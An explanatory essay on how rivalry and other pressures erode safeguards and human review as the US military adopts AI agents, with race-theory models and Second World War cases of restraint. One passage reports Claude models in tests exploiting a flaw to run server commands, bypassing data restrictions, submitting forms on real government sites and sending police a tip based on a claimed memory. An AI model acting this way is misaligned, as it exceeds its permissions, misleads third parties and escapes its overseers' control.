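# How competitive pressure erodes safeguards as militaries and governments adopt AI agents

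## What safeguards, human review and AI agents are

A safeguard is a rule, device, test or office meant to stop a system causing unintended or unlawful harm. Military examples include a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, a trial that a missile must pass before a navy buys it, and a lawyer who reads a target file before anyone fires. Most safeguards take time or money, so competitive pressure gives officials a reason to weaken or skip them. Competitive pressure is the belief that a rival will gain an advantage unless one's own side moves faster or accepts more risk.

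That strain is much older than AI. It matters again because armed forces and government agencies now hand part of their work to AI agents, software that can take actions as well as answer questions, and because some officials respond to calls for caution by pointing to rivals. Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer said of calls to slow AI development that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." The remark doesn't show whether rivalry causes safeguards to weaken or is the reason officials give for changes they would have made anyway.

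### Agents, advice and weapons

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools, with little step-by-step instruction. A chatbot that drafts a memo on request doesn't qualify. A system told to get an intruder off a network does, if it reads the logs, forms a guess, checks the guess and then blocks an account. The US Army wants something close to this. Its Project Griffin aims at a collection of agents that take in feeds from the Army's network sensors and automatically carry out defensive actions, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). Army Cyber Command has gone further on paper. One of its task forces has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, network analysts included, as DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reported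 in October. (Mapping out a team is some way short of fielding one.)

A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the decision to a person. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's command and targeting software, is the best-known military example. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon is roughly one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Even a simple weapon can meet this definition. Israel's Harpy, a drone in use since the 1990s, circles an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the transmitter.

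These terms overlap. "Agent" describes how much the software does by itself between the instruction and the result, while "decision support" and "autonomous weapon" describe what it may do without a person's approval. A single system can therefore be both an agent and a decision-support system. The US Department of Defense, which now uses the name Department of War, launched such a system, the Agent Network, in June 2026. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Three regional commands, for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, are partners in the project, and the software firms Palantir and Lumbra supply much of the technology.

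The release states that Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets. The Department of War's list of projects gives a wider scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. The two descriptions are compatible if a commander approves each strike. Even then, a commander who picks from a list that agents compiled may never learn what they left out.

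### How far the tools have spread

Most military use of AI is much more mundane than targeting. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal to commercial models, opened in December 2025 to service members, civilian staff and contractors. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) that the portal debuted 54 days after the order to launch it. The portal began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon has since added ChatGPT and Grok.

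The most widely cited growth figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, are 80,000 users in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. They come from remarks by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, reported in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). In September, however, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, described the 80,000 as everyone in the department who used generative AI when the second Trump administration arrived, mostly on homemade models, so it is probably not a count of GenAI.mil's first users. Michael also said that the 1.5 million were using AI "every day", but Mazol later said that 1.7 million people had used the platform at all and about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*).

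That same week, Graham reported an official's claim that the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week. Another official had put the total number of users to date at 1.7 million, so either the two were counting different things or one count was out of date. Even so, well over a million people tried the platform within about half a year, and perhaps a third of them used it regularly.

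Counts of agents vary even more. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the Pentagon's research directorate, said that staff had built 100,000 in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). A month later Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the platform had deployed "over 60,000". The gap may be the difference between building an agent and putting it to work. By mid-2026 the Department of War reported "hundreds of thousands" deployed, though in August CNAS still gave 100,000. The highest number, more than half a million, appears in Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page that promotes Google's own tool for building agents.

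Not all of these "agents" meet the definition above. Stanley's examples were agents that query the US Code (the body of federal statutes) and agents that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. A tool that answers questions from a manual is closer to a customised chatbot than to Project Griffin. So the half-million figure is poor evidence that software is acting on its own across the US military, though it does suggest that a very large number of people can now create such tools and that supervision has to work at that scale. When Stanley testified, the platform had 1.2 million users and had trained just over 30,000 people, or about 2.5 per cent of them. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official who was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents conceded that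 keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

### What review is for

A human review requirement is a rule that a person must check or approve an AI system's output or action before or while it takes effect. It gives that person a chance to stop actions like those described in Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website, in some cases on US government sites. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. A person who read the tip before it was sent could have stopped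 it. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Human review takes two main forms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the action waits if that person is tired, distracted or away and doesn't respond. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene, but the action goes ahead if they do nothing. A system like Project Griffin, which would carry out defences automatically, could have at most a human on the loop for the actions it takes without asking.

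Agents complicate this because a person could check their work at many points. Suppose an agent takes forty steps to produce a report, and an officer approves the report. The officer has reviewed the last step, but perhaps nobody has reviewed the other thirty-nine, some of which may have involved outside systems. In the police case, the harmful act was the submission of a form. If that was an intermediate step, a rule requiring approval of only the agent's final output would not have stopped it. "A human reviews what the agent does" can therefore describe quite different levels of protection, depending on which steps the human reviews.

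### Four ways a safeguard weakens

A rule might require a trained officer to approve every change an AI agent makes to a military base's network defences. Such a rule can weaken in four ways, and each leaves different evidence.

- Repeal removes the rule. The base's command issues a new manual without the approval step. Anyone who can get hold of both manuals can compare them and date the change.
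- A waiver is official permission to skip a requirement that stays on the books. A general exempts the base for ninety days during a wave of intrusions. This leaves a signed memo, usually with a reason and sometimes with an end date, though it may be secret.
- Delegation moves the authority to approve an action to a lower level, or approves a class of actions in advance. The colonel lets the sergeant on shift approve changes, or declares that blocking any foreign address is always fine. The trace is an order naming the new approver or the approved class, while the original rule may read exactly as before.
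- Dilution leaves the rule in force while the time, information or skill available for each review shrinks. The agent proposes a hundred times as many changes, and the same officer approves them all. No document records a decision, so the trace is in system logs, staffing tables and training records.

Human review weakens as each reviewer handles more requests. An officer who reviews 60 requests in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each. At 6,000 requests, the officer has under five seconds for each, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, weakens the review further. Every request still has a human approval, so an inspector who checks only for approval will find full compliance.

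Statutory requirements offer partial protection because a legislature sets them. An agency cannot repeal one, and can waive one by itself only if the law allows it. But it can still dilute one by buying faster software without hiring more staff. Historians and journalists can easily find repeals and sometimes find waivers, but they find dilution mainly when an accident or a court case forces the release of logs. A count of documented changes will therefore tend to understate dilution.

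Another problem with using waivers as evidence is that the reason stated in the memo may not be the real one. An official who wants an exemption will cite whatever is most likely to get a signature, and in a defence ministry that is often competition with an enemy. A memo that cites rivalry therefore does not prove that the exemption would have been refused without it.

### Rivalry and its competitors

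The claim that competitive pressure erodes safeguards has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a close enough race between two powers makes erosion almost inevitable, whoever is in charge. The weak version is that rivalry erodes some safeguards under some conditions.

A handful of well-documented cases in which a burdensome safeguard held during a close race could disprove the strong form of the claim. The weak form is nearly certain to be true, because almost any arms race will supply one example, but it is almost useless until someone specifies which safeguards erode and under what conditions. A more useful version, which evidence could disprove, might be that rivalry erodes approvals that slow down every action sooner than it erodes a one-time test before purchase.

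Rivalry can also give militaries a reason to take more care with AI agents. In DefenseScoop's August report, an Army official discussing Project Griffin worried that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would give adversaries something new to attack.

Adoption can also have causes other than competition, and officials' accounts of GenAI.mil include several. Glassman tied its adoption to the loss of staff through a resignation programme and to the extra work created by the war with Iran. Glassman was describing too much work for too few people, rather than a fear that Iran would adopt AI first. Michael attributed adoption to convenience, saying that employees already used such tools at home, nobody knew what the rules at work were, and "we just blew through that". Stanley's testimony placed the whole AI strategy in the context of the need to deter China and of Chinese spending on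 energy and computing. All three were in a position to know. Their accounts do not by themselves show that a safeguard weakened, since adoption can grow under unchanged checks, and Michael said that the platform had clear written policies and guardrails.

Five explanations compete with rivalry, and each would leave its own pattern:

- If cost is the cause, checks loosen after budget or staff cuts, and they loosen just as much in offices with no foreign rival, such as one that pays benefits.
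- If it is convenience, the change starts with users who skip steps, and any order permitting it comes later or never.
- Ideology should show up as a government dropping checks of many kinds at once, including where no rival is in sight, on a timetable that follows elections more than news from abroad.
- Lobbying leaves meetings, draft wording that reappears in the final rule, and a supplier who gains from it.
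- Real gains in reliability would justify looser review with no rival at all. They predict that somebody measured error rates before the change, and that officials relaxed checks only on tasks where errors had become rare.

The Pentagon had disclosed no error rates for GenAI.mil when Constantin (2026) wrote *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* in June, and Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" even for the time the platform saves. The models may well have become reliable enough that people can check their work less closely in many office tasks, but outsiders cannot verify that from what the department has published.

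If rivalry itself were the cause, checks would loosen soon after news of a rival's advance, and most in the units that face that rival directly. Units with the same budget, software and political leaders but no such opponent would keep their checks. Some checks might return if the rival turned out to be behind. Private papers would show officials worrying about the rival before they decided on the change, not only when they had to defend it in public.

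The causes can also work through one another, so they are unlikely to separate cleanly. A supplier lobbying for a looser rule will mention China, and a government that dislikes regulation will find a foreign threat convenient. In such cases, it is more useful to ask whether the check would have survived without the rival than to ask which cause was the "real" one. No document can show this directly, so comparisons between similar organisations under different degrees of threat are better evidence than anyone's stated reasons.

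## Theories of why rivals accept more risk

Two governments can both prefer caution and still take a risk that neither wants, because each fears what the other would do with a lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of how this happens that is simple enough to work through by hand. The model describes a few teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, which is quite different from an army buying software every year, but later models of military races build on it.

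### The basic race

Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions reduce performance, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's AI is switched on, so the losers' precautions do nothing to prevent a disaster.

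A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose A has capability 0.8 and B has 0.5. If both take full precautions (a safety level of 1), their scores are −0.2 and −0.5, and A wins with no risk of disaster. If B then cuts its safety level to 0.5, its score rises to 0. To stay ahead, A must cut its own safety level below 0.8, which raises the risk that its system causes a disaster from zero to just above 20 per cent.

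B can cut again, and whether it wants to depends on enmity. B starts 0.3 behind, so to overtake it must set its safety level at least 0.3 below A's. With A at 0.8 and e = 1, losing is worth nothing to B, while overtaking gives it almost an even chance of success. So B cuts, A responds, and both keep going down until B has nothing left to gain by overtaking. This happens when A's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, here 0.3/e:

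- At e = 1, A ends up at 0.3, with a 70 per cent risk of disaster.
- At e = 0.5, A ends up at 0.6, with a 40 per cent risk.
- At e = 0.3 or below, B would rather let a fully safe A win than overtake it, and there is no risk.

A narrower gap increases the risk. If B had started only 0.1 behind, the risk would have been 80 per cent even at the moderate enmity of 0.5.

All this assumes that both sides know both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a ceiling, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these overall chances of disaster:

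| Teams | µ | Enmity | No capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. Complete ignorance of capability is always at least as safe as knowledge, but learning about rivals' capability lowers the risk in the table's first row and raises it in the third.

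For AI agents, s could represent the time an officer spends checking what an agent proposes. But the model covers only safeguards that reduce performance. It leaves out tests that make a weapon both safer and more capable by finding faults.

### What later models change

In the basic race, the higher score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race between two states in which luck plays a part. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how much a lead matters. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins about 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 73 per cent at m = 10 and nearly always at m = 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states have more reason to give up safety for a lead when it is more likely to bring victory.

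Luck partly reverses the earlier result on information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Below that, where luck matters more, openness is safer. When capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races, and a little luck quickly makes cutting corners less attractive to two evenly matched states. When capabilities are secret, a weak state takes risks without knowing whether it needs to, and its behaviour changes more slowly as luck increases.

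Emery-Xu and colleagues also extend the basic race, in which only the winner can cause a disaster, to a version in which the loser can too. This is closer to the situation with AI agents, because two rival militaries would both be running agents, and either's could cause an incident. Both states choose less safety here, because each still bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In another extension, they assume that a democracy minds disasters more than an autocracy does, and find that it takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy.

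The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are weaker than their mathematics. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4, yet by 1965 the American total was more than 1,000. The false belief plausibly sped up the start of that build-up, but it can't explain why the build-up continued after the belief was corrected. A larger arsenal is also not the same as a dropped safeguard. Similarly, fear of a German bomb helps explain why scientists on the atomic bomb project accepted risks, but Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary ones after Germany's defeat had become apparent.

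Neither of these models allows states to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology now or learn more about it first. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. If it learns enough, it can deploy without risk.

Making the technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity (0.3), both states hold back from the most powerful version when each attempt carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, but deploy it at every stage when the risk is below about 17 per cent. If engineers reduce the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from roughly 4 to 17 per cent, given the example's other settings. Economists call this risk compensation. It is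 less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they may already be deploying their riskiest systems, in which case any safety improvement helps.

Stafford and colleagues apply the point to human review. They write that major militaries have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of what might happen without a human in the loop. A partial gain in reliability could persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough, even though substantial risks remain. Governments would then drop the review requirement because the technology had improved, and rivalry would give them a reason to use the improvement at once.

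Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about when a race is most dangerous. In the basic race, the risk peaks when the two sides are level. For Stafford and colleagues, if enmity is high, the worst case can be a state that is behind but could still win with what it has. Such a state deploys early because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it takes more care. A state too far behind to win gives up. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests a similar result.

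### Money, organisation and who cuts corners

These models treat a state as a single decision-maker that chooses a level of safety. Adoption-capacity theory starts instead from the fact that defence ministries have many parts, such as budget offices, test ranges and promotion boards, and some move much faster than others. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it.

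Aircraft carriers illustrate the second part. The Royal Navy invented them in 1918 but was so good at fighting with battleships that it saw carriers mainly as bases for spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields. Horowitz expected militaries to adopt AI just as unevenly. Software that sorts drone footage is easy to adopt because it threatens nobody's career. Replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones is hard because fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force.

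Horowitz doesn't ask who will cut corners, but the theory suggests that rich militaries in a hurry might. They can buy access to a commercial model cheaply and quickly, but checking its work takes people whom they must recruit, train and promote. Horowitz lists reliability assurance for AI among the skills that leading militaries will need. A rich military can therefore have the software this year and the reviewers several years later. GenAI.mil, with its quick launch and few trained users, fits this pattern. The delay dilutes safeguards even if nobody decides to weaken them.

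On this account a foreign threat would speed up spending more than it speeds up organisational change, so it would widen the gap between tools and reviewers. So would a domestic deadline. (Jeffrey Legro's rival theory, that a service's culture decides which restraints it keeps, would expect some services to resist both.)

Horowitz also gives a reason why states may fear their rivals more than the facts justify. States can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier by satellite, but progress in AI is hard to measure from outside, so they tend to assume the worst.

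### Whether there has to be a race

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the phrase "AI arms race" is wrong. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a standard definition of an arms race, which requires rivals' military spending to grow by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a historical average of 4 or 5 per cent. Pentagon spending on AI research in 2020 was about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. The share was still only about 1 per cent when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Scharre in October 2025. Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whoever learns to use the technology best.

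AI's small share of military budgets doesn't show how fast AI spending is growing, and it could be growing very fast. Scharre argues that it is still far too small to set off the spiral in total military spending that the definition of an arms race requires. Safeguards can erode even if that definition isn't met, because an official who believes in a race can skip a test anyway. Scharre accepts this, and warns that talk of a race could itself cause militaries to cut corners on testing.

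Scharre's evidence of corner-cutting is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under "schedule pressures", the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. The case is therefore good evidence that time pressure leads programmes to cut testing, though it provides no evidence that rivalry creates that pressure.

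### Don't commanders want weapons that work?

Officers whose lives depend on a system have a strong reason to want it tested. Horowitz expects operators to use AI only where it is at least as effective or reliable as what they already have, and Scharre agrees that militaries want trusted systems and control over their own forces. This incentive is a serious objection to the basic race model, which assumes that safety always reduces performance.

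Self-interest only partly restrains risk-taking, however. The officer who will use a weapon is rarely the person responsible for its schedule. Militaries also tolerate accidents that few employers would. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents accounted for nearly a third of deaths among US service members. Nor is self-interest enough to stop a race. Stafford and colleagues tried a version of their model in which a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it, and their main results held because losing to the rival would still harm that state.

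Safeguards also serve purposes other than reliability. A targeting system that never endangers its own side can still misidentify civilians, and its users may not find out. A military that wants dependable weapons is therefore much more likely to keep the checks that protect its own people than those that protect outsiders.

### Race as pretext

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and their allies use a purported race with China to discard safety thresholds that engineers established during a real arms race. They focus on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target a thousand times lower. He also held that in a democracy, technical experts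 should measure the risk and let others decide how much is acceptable.

If a country could set strict limits while competing with the Soviet Union, competition with China can't make loose limits unavoidable. This is a good argument against the strong claim that rivalry makes the erosion of safeguards almost inevitable. It would be stronger if Starr's numbers had been for weapons rather than power stations, where a delay did much less military harm.

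The charge of pretext is harder to support. It requires people who invoke the race without believing that it justifies what they do, and Khlaaf and West work mainly from public arguments, which can't separate a cynic from a believer. The belief might also be sincere and wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. (China could still be competing hard over military uses of ordinary AI.)

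Khlaaf and West are more convincing on how terms change meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the case then shows that the system meets it. They found that Google DeepMind's safety framework used the term to mean a way of setting that level. If a ministry adopted this looser meaning, its rule requiring a safety case could keep its wording but require much less. This resembles dilution, except that the standard changes and the reviewer may have as much time as before.

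### Secrecy and hidden failures

Most technologies spread slowly because their failures are public and expensive. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, for example, a judge notices. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that failures do less to slow adoption in the armed forces because war rewards small advantages, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the burden of failure, and classification keeps outsiders from seeing how systems perform. In its 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon tells staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

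Secrecy can keep a military from knowing how unsafe its own AI systems are. The race models leave this out because they assume that every team knows exactly how safe its system is. A military that hides failures from courts and legislators loses some of the people who would have alerted it to problems. Secrecy within the organisation can also hide failures from commanders, a danger Scott Sagan describes in his work on nuclear accidents. A force that underestimates its own risk will cut safeguards further than the models imply, even if it correctly weighs its estimate of the risk against the benefits.

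Hiding capabilities from a rival may ease or intensify a race, depending on how decisive the race is, but hiding failures from one's own overseers has no such upside. Sullivan's argument is difficult to test because the same secrecy that might cause more failures also prevents outsiders from counting them. Sullivan acknowledges this problem with Israel's targeting software, whose actual accuracy is unknown.

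### What the theories predict

The theories disagree enough for evidence to favour some of them over others.

- If a small lead matters more where seconds decide the outcome, approval of each action should go first in work such as missile defence and network defence. It should last longer in logistics or personnel work.
- Armstrong and colleagues would expect the most corner-cutting between rivals who know they are level. On the account of Stafford and colleagues, a bitter rival that is behind but still in contention may cut more, then take more care once it catches up.
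- When news arrives that a rival is far behind, a government that sincerely feared it should restore some checks or at least stop removing them. A government using the rival as a pretext will find another reason.
- Risk compensation would show up as looser review soon after a measured gain in reliability, followed by more incidents in total, even though each use had become safer.
- Adoption-capacity theory implies that users and tools will multiply faster than trained reviewers and testers, with or without a foreign threat. Dilution should then be commoner than repeal.
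- Safeguards that protect a force's own crews should outlast those that protect outsiders, especially in classified programmes, where outsiders can't see what went wrong.

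## Restraint with gas, submarines and bombing in the Second World War

When Britain and Germany went to war in September 1939, neither was supposed to use poison gas, sink merchant ships without warning or bomb cities. By the end of 1940, the restraints on submarine warfare and bombing had collapsed. Neither country used gas against the other before Germany surrendered, even though both had large stocks. *Cooperation under Fire* (Legro, 1995) uses German, British, American and Soviet documents to explain why only the restraint on gas lasted.

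Comparing the three restraints can show whether rivalry is enough by itself to explain which restraints fail, though it can't show that rivalry is harmless. The same governments were fighting the same war, so the rivalry was roughly the same in all three cases. If its intensity decided whether a safeguard survives, the three restraints should have fared alike. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was more desperate in June 1940 than in October 1939, and gas, torpedoes and bombs do different jobs.

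Three explanations compete:

- Military advantage: a government drops a restraint when breaking it would help win the war, after allowing for how the enemy and neutral countries would respond.
- The legal norm: clear, long-standing and widely accepted rules should last longest.
- Organisational culture: a service that has built its doctrine around a forbidden method will push to use it, and a service that hasn't will neglect the method even when it might help.

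### Submarines and merchant ships

The submarine rule was the strongest of the three on paper. Article 22 of the 1930 London naval treaty allowed a submarine to sink a merchant ship only after putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted only if land or another ship was close enough to make them safe. The exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search, according to the text on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database.

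The rest of the 1930 treaty expired in 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. A separate protocol repeated the article word for word so that other countries could join. Britain, the United States, Japan and Italy signed on 6 November 1936, and Germany joined 17 days later, according to the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List*. Lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists the protocol as still in force, with 53 parties.

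Germany was the first to break the protocol. Hitler initially ordered submarine captains to obey it, but on the first day of the war with Britain one of them sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship. Over the following weeks German orders exempted one class of ship after another, including ships that used their radios, sailed without lights or carried guns. In August 1940 Germany declared a zone around Britain in which its submarines could sink almost any ship. No government ever repealed the protocol, but the German navy's exceptions left it with little practical effect.

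Each navy's culture explains its use of submarines better than military advantage does. Germany had reasons for restraint. It had only 57 submarines in September 1939, too few to cut off Britain, and unrestricted attacks had helped to bring the United States into the previous war. But the German navy remembered how close its submarines had come to stopping British trade in 1917, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, had spent the late 1930s preparing crews to attack convoys. The Royal Navy thought of submarines mainly as support for its battle fleet, and British captains kept to the rules for about seven months, until the fighting over Norway in the spring of 1940.

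Dönitz's lawyers later argued at the Nuremberg war crimes tribunal that a submarine's own safety came before rescue and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. In the judgment, which the history site PHDN reproduces, the judges replied that a captain who couldn't rescue the crew had to let the ship go. They found that Dönitz had violated the protocol but did not base his sentence on those breaches. This was because of a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and written evidence from Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

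### The American order of December 1941

Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, sent the order "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare" at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The navy's records show that the order was neither revenge nor panic.

Joel Ira Holwitt, a US Navy submariner and historian, reconstructed the decision in a 2009 book, *Execute Against Japan*. The steps, as set out in a review of the book, HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, began a year before the attack:

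- In December 1940 a new war plan let fleet commanders in the Pacific name areas closed to merchant ships. They could capture ships that entered but not sink them.
- In February 1941 Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, to assume that Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas. That made every ship there a legitimate target.
- By September Stark and his chief planner, Richmond Kelly Turner, had resolved to authorise unrestricted attacks as soon as war began, without waiting for a Japanese violation to answer.
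- On 27 November Stark told Hart that permission would come at once when war started.

The first two steps are delegation in the sense used earlier. The fleet commander received authority to define the area, and then a blanket assumption replaced the captain's judgement about each ship, without any change to the treaty's wording.

In March 1941 the navy's own senior advisory body, the General Board, rejected a Naval War College memo that recommended unrestricted warfare against Japan, but Stark kept the memo. Wisecup (2010), reviewing *Execute Against Japan*, adds that Stark knew the State Department would never agree and so chose not to ask before the war. No surviving document shows that the civilian leadership took part in the decision. HistoryNet's reviewer doubts that this proves they were uninvolved, because President Roosevelt followed naval business closely and liked to keep deniability.

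Rivalry was probably the cause in this case, though it worked more slowly than the timing of the order suggests. The historian Samuel Flagg Bemis, quoted in another review of *Execute Against Japan* (Morgan, 2016), called the motives "coolly, studiously strategic". Japan depended on imports, and submarines were the only American ships that could reach its trade routes at the start of the war. American planners had been preparing for a naval war with Japan since 1906, and they increasingly expected a long war of attrition. Stark and Turner made the decision privately and without using Japanese conduct as an excuse, which is decent evidence that the strategic motive was real.

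The cultural explanation fits this case poorly, because American submariners had not built their doctrine around sinking freighters. According to Wisecup, they trained to attack fast, armoured warships, and many believed that torpedoing a merchant ship without warning would legally make them pirates. Very few of the tactics they later used existed before the war, and the navy learned how to fight without the restraint only after dropping it.

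In 1935 Hyman Rickover, a young officer who later headed the US nuclear submarine programme, predicted that navies would ignore the treaty's rule because it protected armed merchant ships as fully as unarmed ones, even though a single gun could destroy a submarine that surfaced to give a warning. The rule was clearly worded and nearly every naval power had signed it, but it required submarines to give up surprise, their main advantage.

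### Bombing cities

The limits on bombing had much less basis in law. Lawyers had drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them. When war began, Roosevelt appealed to both sides not to bomb civilians in undefended towns, and both agreed on condition that their enemies did the same.

German aircraft bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, and Germany presented both attacks as support for troops besieging a defended city. But the restraint between Britain and Germany largely held for eight months. On 15 May 1940 the British government allowed its bombers to attack industrial targets in the Ruhr, where factories and homes stood close together. In August German crews dropped bombs on central London, probably by mistake, and the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night. Germany began its sustained bombing of London in September. By February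 1942 the main target in British orders was the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

Legro argues that Britain moved first because the Royal Air Force had justified its existence as a separate service with the claim that bombers could win a war by striking the enemy's homeland. The German air force had planned mostly to support armies, and for a while it was more hesitant to bomb British cities than the Royal Air Force was to bomb German ones.

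The results of the early British raids support this reading. In 1941 an official study of bombing photographs found that only about a third of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The air force had pressed for a kind of bombing it could not yet carry out, so proven military advantage can't have been the reason for the decision of May 1940. But that decision came five days after Germany invaded France and Churchill became prime minister. A desperate cabinet with no other way to hit Germany might have sent bombers whatever its air force believed.

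### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its production. Many countries, including Britain, reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so between the major powers the protocol worked as a ban on first use. The United States and Japan had signed but not ratified it. Legally, it was weaker than the submarine protocol but stronger than any law on bombing.

Neither Britain nor Germany used gas on the battlefield against the other, but the war put pressure on that restraint. In the summer of 1940 the British government prepared to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if German troops landed. In July 1944 Churchill asked the military to study gas attacks on German cities, and the planners advised against them. Germany made thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies did not have, but did not use it even as defeat approached.

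Military culture is a plausible explanation for the restraint with gas. The German army had built its doctrine on fast movement, and gas contaminates the ground that an advancing army has to cross. British officers had little enthusiasm for gas either. Both armies kept stocks and protective equipment, but neither had made gas central to how it expected to win. Churchill's request is a useful test of this explanation because a political leader wanted the option of using gas and the military professionals resisted. It isn't decisive, because the planners objected that gas would hamper the Allied advance and invite retaliation against British civilians. Those objections concern advantage, and they don't show whether the planners were also defending the way they preferred to fight.

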